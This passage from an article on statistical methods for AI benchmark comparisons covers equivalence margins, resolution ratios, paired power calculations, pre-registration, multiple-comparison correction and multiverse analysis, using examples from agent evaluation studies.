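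Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick one that fits the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), set a margin of 4.5 points in advance. One comparison on 196 questions met this margin, and the study counts it as a confirmed null. Another comparison, with fewer questions, ruled out only effects larger than 15.2 points, so the study labels it "unresolved".

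If there is no agreed margin, researchers can report the tightest one that the data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for every pre-registered comparison in which it found no effect, alongside the minimum detectable effect. It calls these margins exclusion bounds, because they show which effects the data rule out without implying that the rest are unimportant. Where the bound is too wide to be useful, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. The 19- and 29-point figures above are exclusion bounds.

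In very large studies, by contrast, an effect too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen, so it also reports how tightly the data bound the effect. A difference can be significantly above or below zero and still lie well within a sensible margin, so the two kinds of test don't contradict each other.

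Equivalence tests benefit from pairing as much as other tests do, but only if researchers record which results come from the same problem instance. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) has results for 5,000 instances in each condition but no record linking the two results for each instance. A paired test was therefore impossible, and the paper describes its main equivalence claim as only suggestive.

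### The resolution ratio

Kotawala proposes that leaderboards publish a resolution ratio next to each gap between two models:

$$q = \frac{N}{N^*}$$

$N$ is the number of questions in the benchmark, and $N^*$ is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A gap counts as resolved if $q$ is at least 1. In his 40 comparisons of small open models, 11 gaps were unresolved, including all seven of 2 percentage points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved.

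This is a stricter standard than significance. A gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors but resolved only at 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. When a gap is just significant, the benchmark has about half the questions needed to resolve it. For example, the gap between the two models on HellaSwag had a chi-square p-value of 0.049. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, and resolving that gap would take 20,255.

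In the Hack The Box study, the ratio is 0.97 for patching and access, 0.24 for access and complete defence, and 0.03 for access and operational defence. With clustering by machine, the ratio for even the main comparison drops to 0.49.

Kotawala points out that, for a single comparison, the ratio adds no information to the p-value. It is useful mainly because a number of questions is easier to grasp than a p-value. A ratio below 1 doesn't show that two models are equal or invalidate a significant result.

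$N^*$ is very unstable when the observed gap is small. The figure of 1,440 pairs for operational defence comes from 9 discordant pairs in one direction and 7 in the other. With 10 and 7 it would have been about 670, and with 8 and 7 about 5,400. By any of these figures, 46 pairs are far too few, but 1,440 shouldn't be the target for a new study. Researchers should base that target on the smallest difference that would matter to them.

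### Power computed from the observed effect

Kotawala also warns against a common misuse of power calculations. After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true difference equaled the observed one, then use that power to argue about whether the difference is real.

This observed power is determined by the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and a non-significant result always has less. Reporting that a non-significant study had low observed power therefore adds nothing to the p-value.

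Observed power can also reverse the meaning of the evidence if readers treat a non-significant result as better evidence of no difference when power is higher. Observed power is about 28% for access and complete defence and 8% for access and operational defence. Readers would therefore see stronger evidence for parity in the comparison with complete defence, even though the observed gap there is three times as large. The minimum detectable effect avoids this problem because it depends on the standard error and not on the size of the observed gap.

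### A calculator error that halves the sample

Many power calculators are designed for two separate groups. Kotawala shows that adapting their sample size to paired data by multiplying it by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within pairs, can give half the correct number of pairs.

In his example, the two models have success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, and the correct number of pairs is 1,028. Some formulas return 736, which multiplied by 0.7 gives 515. This is too low because 736 accounts for the variance of only one model's results, while the difference between two models includes the variance of both. When success rates are close, as is common for neighbours on a leaderboard, the shortcut gives almost exactly half the correct number.

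According to Kotawala, Cohen's textbook formula, G\*Power and the R package pwr return 736 for this example, and the Python package statsmodels returns 1,471. This may not be right for every tool, because a calculator for two groups should return roughly 1,471 for each group at these rates. Multiplying 1,471 by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is almost correct. Researchers can run this example through their own software to see which number it returns.

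A calculation made for paired data is safer. G\*Power has a separate option for McNemar's test, which takes the discordant rate and the within-pair odds ratio as inputs. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains this option.

### A null result on 70 shared prompts

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave the same 70 management consulting tasks to three agents that search for information and write reports. A report was acceptable if it passed at least 80% of its factual checks, averaged at least 2.5 out of 3 on five expert ratings, and had no rating of zero.

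OpenAI's o3-deep-research produced acceptable reports for 11 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 9 each. The paired results were:

| Pair | Both accepted | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude | 1 | 10 | 8 | 51 | 0.815 |
| o3 and Gemini | 3 | 8 | 6 | 53 | 0.791 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0 | 9 | 9 | 52 | 1.000 |

Asthana and colleagues call the agents statistically indistinguishable on this measure, which does not mean the agents are equally good. The researchers describe the order of the acceptance rates as "a point estimate without paired-test significance support" and list the small sample as a limitation.

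Their caution is justified. For o3 and Claude, the minimum detectable effect is about 17 points, more than either agent's acceptance rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.0 to 14.7 points (both recalculated). They plan to roughly double the number of tasks, which would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 12 points. Pairing didn't help here because only one task had acceptable reports from both agents, about as many as we would expect if their results were independent.

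The same reports also received a score from 0 to 100, and on this measure the agents differed clearly. Claude averaged 38.5 and o3 61.4 (p = 0.001 in a paired rank-based test, after correction for multiple comparisons). About half of that gap comes from a rule that sets a report's score to zero if any expert rating is zero, which happened to 41% of Claude's reports and 10% of o3's. Without the rule, the averages were 50.2 and 61.5. Asthana and colleagues did not take the acceptance rates as proof that the agents were equally good, a conclusion these scores would have contradicted.

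## What does a pre-registered analysis plan add to a small comparison?

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the researchers would have run the same test on the same outcome whatever the data looked like. If the results influenced those choices, the real false-positive rate can be far above the stated 5%. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before anyone has seen the data.

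(All figures for the Hack The Box study in this section are recalculations from the match results, except where the text says that Balassone and colleagues reported them.)

### How later choices inflate false positives

If two agents are equally good and researchers measure two unrelated outcomes and report whichever has the lower p-value, they have a 9.75% chance of reporting a difference that is significant at the 5% level. With five outcomes, the chance is 23%.

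Real choices usually overlap more than this, but their effects still accumulate. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated studies with no true effect. Choosing between two correlated outcomes raised the false-positive rate to 9.5%. Adding ten participants per group whenever the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7%. Combining four such choices raised it to 61%.

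This can happen even when researchers are honest and run only one test, if they would have chosen a different test had the data come out differently. Someone who notices that four repeated machines account for the whole gap in the Hack The Box study could easily decide that clustering by machine is essential or that it is needlessly strict, and either argument would sound reasonable.

### Six p-values for one comparison

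The table shows six defensible ways to compare initial access with patching:

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.011 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.017 |
| Fisher | 0.019 |
| Sign-flip by match | 0.049 |
| Sign-flip by machine | 0.135 |
| Sign test by match | 0.18 |

The last test is the simplest and uses only which role had more successes in each match. Patching led in 10 matches, access led in 4, and 9 were tied. The test ignores the size of each lead, so it loses some power, but it doesn't need the sign-flip test's assumption about those sizes.

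Four of the six results are significant. A team could have found a respectable reason to choose any of the six, so it could have reported a significant or a null result, whichever it wanted.

The choice of outcome matters even more. Balassone and colleagues recorded three stages of attack and four of defence. Six teams went beyond initial access and captured a user flag (a hidden string that an ordinary account can read), and one of them also captured a root flag. The extra defence stage is detecting a flaw, which 28 teams did. Pairing each attack stage with each defence stage gives 12 comparisons. Defence has a significant advantage in 7 of them under Fisher's test, and attack has a non-significant lead in 2.

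Even if initial access is the only measure of attack, the three definitions of defence give three comparisons, so Holm's correction triples the smallest p-value. This raises Fisher's p-value for patching from 0.019 to 0.058 and the exact McNemar p-value from 0.0169 to 0.0507. Only the mid-p McNemar result stays significant at the 0.05 level, with a corrected p-value of 0.032.

The headline result needs this correction unless the researchers named patching as the only main comparison before the matches. A public plan would show whether they did. Their stated null hypothesis mentions only access and patching, but their methods section lists all three comparisons, so a reader could reasonably treat them as one family.

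### How strong is the plan?

Plans differ in how much a reader has to take on trust:

| When the researchers fix the plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| After collecting the data, before analysing them | Choosing a test for its p-value, if nobody looked at the results |
| Before collecting the data, on their own word | Adapting the plan to the data, if their account is accurate |
| Before collecting the data, in a public registry | Changing the plan later without leaving a trace |
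| Before collecting the data, as a registered report | Also, leaving a null result unpublished |

For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the study is run and agrees to publish it whatever the results. The reviewers can also point out a weak test while it can still be changed.

Balassone and colleagues' plan belongs in the second row. They write that they finalised it before data collection, but their methods section doesn't link to the plan or to a registry, so readers can't check whether it named Fisher's test, a main comparison or a number of matches. Kim and colleagues similarly say that they "pre-specified" their 450-run comparison of teams with and without enforced roles, but that word alone doesn't show whether they fixed the analysis before or after the runs.

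Singh's plan for DreamBench-SWE, the benchmark of agent memory, falls between the second and third rows. Singh froze it as a file on 3 July 2026, three days before the main run, and published a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash proves that the published plan is the one Singh hashed, but it proves the date only if someone else recorded the hash at the time, as a registry does automatically.

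Detailed plans also reveal near misses that might otherwise go unnoticed. Singh's plan required agents without any memory system to pass at least 80% of the warm-up sessions, so that later failures could count as memory failures. They passed 287 of 360 (79.7%), one short of the threshold. Singh reported the miss and did not treat every later failure of these agents as a memory failure.

### Correcting across a family of comparisons

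Holm's correction depends on how many comparisons count as one family, and researchers can choose that number after seeing the results too.

*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) studies whether a record of how an agent repaired a failed task helps with a related task. In one comparison, agents received either a short summary of the accepted repair or the same summary plus the repair steps. Of 100 tasks, they passed 40 with the summary alone and 52 with the steps added. Fourteen tasks passed only when the steps were included and 2 passed only when they were left out, so the exact McNemar p-value is 0.0042.

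This was one of 24 main comparisons, which Zhang and Lin divided into families of nine, nine and six. The result had the smallest p-value in its family of six, so Holm's method multiplies that p-value by 6, giving 0.025, which is significant. If all 24 comparisons form a single family, six have smaller p-values, so the multiplier is 18 and the adjusted p-value is 0.075, which is not significant.

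Either family is defensible, since the smaller one contains the comparisons that address the same question and the larger one covers every main claim in the paper. Zhang and Lin report both p-values and state that their analysis was retrospective, so readers can see how much depends on the choice. A pre-registered plan would have fixed the family before the results were known. It would not have changed the fact that many of the tasks share a project, which also weakens this result. A sign-flip test by project gives a p-value of 0.047 before correction and 0.28 within the family of six.

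Choi and colleagues fixed a family of 33 comparisons in advance for their benchmark of agents' permissions. With 33 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0015 to be significant. An exact McNemar test then needs at least 11 discordant pairs, all in the same direction, instead of the usual six. Their comparisons had 16 pairs each, and in the clearest cases all 16 differed in the same direction. Correction raises the p-value of such a result from 0.00003 to 0.001. Effects this large remain significant after almost any correction, but a moderate effect on 16 pairs could not have reached significance.

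Kim and colleagues' strongest comparison had a p-value of 0.038, which would have looked like a finding if reported alone. It rose to 0.113 after correction for the family of comparisons they had planned.

A family of comparisons can also shrink during a study. In a follow-up to the main DreamBench-SWE run, Singh planned to compare six memory systems with no memory at all, but three of the six failed compatibility checks before they produced any results. Singh kept them in the family with a p-value of 1, which meant multiplying the other three p-values by 6, 5 and 4 instead of 3, 2 and 1. All three stayed far below 0.05. The rule is strict, since a system that never ran can't produce a false positive, but it stops anyone from making the correction milder by finding a reason to drop a comparison.

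### When to stop collecting data

Researchers who test repeatedly as the data come in, and stop once the result is significant, have several chances at a false positive. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the overall false positive rate is about 14%. A sequential plan allows these repeated tests by using a stricter level for each one, about 1.6% if there are five.

The Hack The Box study shows how quickly a small sample can change. Assuming that the match numbers follow the order of play, these would have been the results after each of the last five matches:

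| Matches played | Intrusions | Patches | Fisher | Exact McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 | 17 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 21 | 13 | 21 | 0.12 | 0.096 |
| 22 | 13 | 23 | 0.0503 | 0.041 |
| 23 | 13 | 25 | 0.019 | 0.017 |

In the last four matches, all eight teams patched something and none broke in. Those matches took place on Illogical, Opera and Circus, the three machines where patching did best. If the platform had closed one match earlier, Fisher's test would not have been significant.

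Balassone and colleagues stopped because the platform closed for reasons unrelated to their results, so the stopping point doesn't bias the test. We know this only because the closure was public. When researchers end a study themselves, readers can't tell whether the results influenced the decision unless the plan set a sample size or an end date.

### What a plan cannot do

A plan sets the choice of test in advance, but it doesn't make the test's assumptions true. If Balassone and colleagues had registered McNemar's test on 46 pairs, the pairs would still have shared matches and machines. Registering Fisher's test wouldn't have made it conservative either.

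A pre-registered plan can commit researchers to a poor choice, so a good plan specifies how they will check the main assumptions and what they will do if a check fails.

A plan also doesn't make up for having already seen similar data. Singh wrote the plan for the follow-up after the main run. In the main run, agents passed 89 of 180 runs with a simple log of past events and 21 of 180 without memory. The follow-up repeated this comparison on the same 60 tasks, with 82 and 21 passes. The new runs are a fair check on whether the first result came from random variation between runs. But if the 60 tasks happened to favor the log, the follow-up would have the same bias, even with a plan.

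### Evidence from other fields

Psychology, economics and medicine have used pre-registration for longer. The evidence suggests that it helps when the plan is detailed and someone checks it.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The format may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, and many registered reports retest earlier findings that people already doubted.

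In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised economics trials in 15 leading journals and looked for signs of p-hacking, such as too many results just past the threshold for significance. Trials that had only been registered showed no less p-hacking than the rest, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. We should expect this, because a registry entry that gives a title and a general question leaves most of the analysis choices open. However, the trials were not randomly assigned to have a plan, and more careful researchers may be more likely to write one.

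Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. The changes mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and the statistical analysis. Many deviations are sensible, but readers can judge them only if researchers disclose them.

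*High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) reported that four laboratories had replicated most of their 16 new findings, and credited practices that included pre-registration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, the authors had not pre-registered the analyses behind the title's claim, although the paper said they had, and they had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The individual experiments had registered plans, but readers would have had to open them to discover that they didn't cover the main conclusion.

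### A registered trial of AI assistance

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a pre-registered randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

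The main outcome was completing the core of the process. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group (p = 0.759). The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where its success rate was 68.8% compared with 55.3% (p = 0.059). An analysis chosen after the results were known pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

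By registering a main outcome, the plan kept the null result in first place and marked the pooled estimate as a later idea. Without the plan, it would have been easy to lead with the cell result or the pooled estimate. Registration also matters because both p-values match a one-sided Fisher's test, which tests only for a benefit from language models. A two-sided test would give about 0.10 for growing cells (recalculated). One-sided tests are legitimate if researchers choose them in advance, but a reader would be suspicious of one chosen later.

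With 5 completions in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed about 13, more than twice the rate, for a significant result (recalculated). The plan couldn't change that, so the null result on the main outcome is little evidence for or against smaller benefits. The pooled estimate is probably the better guide to the size of the effect, though it is weaker evidence that an effect exists.

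### Should researchers register AI evaluations?

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed lists of registration questions for different kinds of language-technology studies in *Preregistering NLP Research*, and argued for registered reports. Hofman and colleagues (2023) offered a short template for machine learning in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. A common problem in that field is that researchers adjust a model after seeing its score on the test data.

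Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) set out the objections to preregistration in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, which is written as a dialogue. One objection is that researchers can run an experiment first and register it afterwards. Others are that preregistration could push the field towards safe, confirmatory studies, or let people claim ideas they never test.

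The first objection seems the most serious for agent benchmarks. A clinical trial is hard to run secretly because it takes years and leaves records in many places. A match in the Hack The Box study cost about $8, so anyone could play 20 in a weekend, keep the favourable set-up and then register a plan to test it. The plan's time stamp would not reveal the earlier matches.

Researchers can partly address this by listing all their pilot runs in the plan, although this still relies on their honesty. Using tasks that didn't exist at registration is better. Kim and colleagues' benchmark generates its tasks from seeds, and they hold some seeds back. If an outside party picks the seeds after registration, the researchers can't have tried those versions. They may still have tried similar ones, so this protects against luck on particular versions but not against tuning to the type of task.

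The objection that registration discourages exploration is weaker, because a plan can allow for exploratory analyses. Labelling an analysis as exploratory is useful only if the conclusions drawn from it are treated as exploratory too. Balassone and colleagues labelled their breakdown by type of flaw as exploratory and noted that they hadn't corrected it for multiple testing, but they still concluded from four attempts that agents "struggle with traditional database attacks".

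Peer review of a registered report can take months, and a model may be out of date or retired by the time it ends. Anthropic retired the model in the Hack The Box study about 13 months after its release. Companies can also change a hosted model without notice. Choi and colleagues note that the provider of one of their models didn't give a permanent version identifier, so the model's name and the test date don't guarantee that anyone else will get the same model. An ordinary registry entry takes an afternoon, so it is more realistic than a registered report for most benchmarks.

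Software faults cause deviations that nobody can plan in detail. Choi and colleagues discovered after their runs that their program had failed to recognise some of one model's commands. They kept the original outputs, rescored 1,760 of them with a corrected program and said that this change was not pre-registered. Rescoring couldn't repair one experiment, because the missed commands would have changed the model's next input, so they excluded that experiment and ran it again. This seems a good way to handle such problems. Singh also disclosed discarding an entire first run after an audit found that agents could have read the hidden answers.

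### What a usable plan contains

A plan should be specific enough that two people who follow it independently would get the same p-value. It doesn't have to be long. The following would do for a repeat of the Hack The Box study on a similar platform:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Main comparison | Initial access against operational defence on the same machine |
| Scoring | Written rules for each outcome; two people score every log separately |
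| Cluster | The machine |
| Main test | Two-sided sign-flip test by machine, at the 5% level |
| Other comparisons | Access against patching and against complete defence, with Holm's correction for the two |
| Amount of data | One match on each of 100 machines, or as many as possible by a fixed date |
| Interim tests | None |
| Failed runs | An agent that crashes has failed; a match that the platform interrupts is repeated |
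| Human help | None after the match starts |
| Model | The exact version, and a named replacement if it becomes unavailable |
| Earlier runs | All pilot matches, with their results |

Some of these rows address specific weaknesses in the original study. Balassone and colleagues scored access and patching by reading the logs themselves, which leaves room for judgement about what counts as a fix. People also redirected agents during matches. Neither practice is unusual, but both let someone who knows the hypothesis affect the outcome.

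The main comparison here uses operational defence because a patch that takes down the service rarely succeeds in practice. Other researchers might prefer to compare patching. If results vary between machines as much as they did in the original, 100 machines would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points. The plan fixes a date in case of another sudden closure. If a closure comes early, the researchers run the planned test on the data they have and report the larger minimum detectable effect.

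The paper should list every deviation from the pre-registered plan, with the reason and, where possible, the result the planned analysis would have given.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Once the data exist, it is too late to register a plan. The alternative is to run all the reasonable analyses and publish all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) called this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The table of six p-values above is a small example.

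Giving several analysts the same data shows readers how much a result depends on the analyst. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Someone who read only one team's report would not have known that the teams disagreed.

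However, researchers who report a multiverse should say which assumptions its significant results depend on, not just count those results. Four of the six p-values for access and patching are below 0.05, but none of those four tests allows for repeated matches on the same machine. If the conclusion is about machines in general, all four tests share this flaw, so their agreement adds no support for it.

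Researchers who run a multiverse analysis must decide which analyses are reasonable, and including many weak tests can make any finding look fragile. The plain sign test, for example, is somewhat weak because it ignores the size of each paired difference. If researchers have not yet seen the results, they can register one main analysis and the alternatives they will report, so that the results can't influence either choice.
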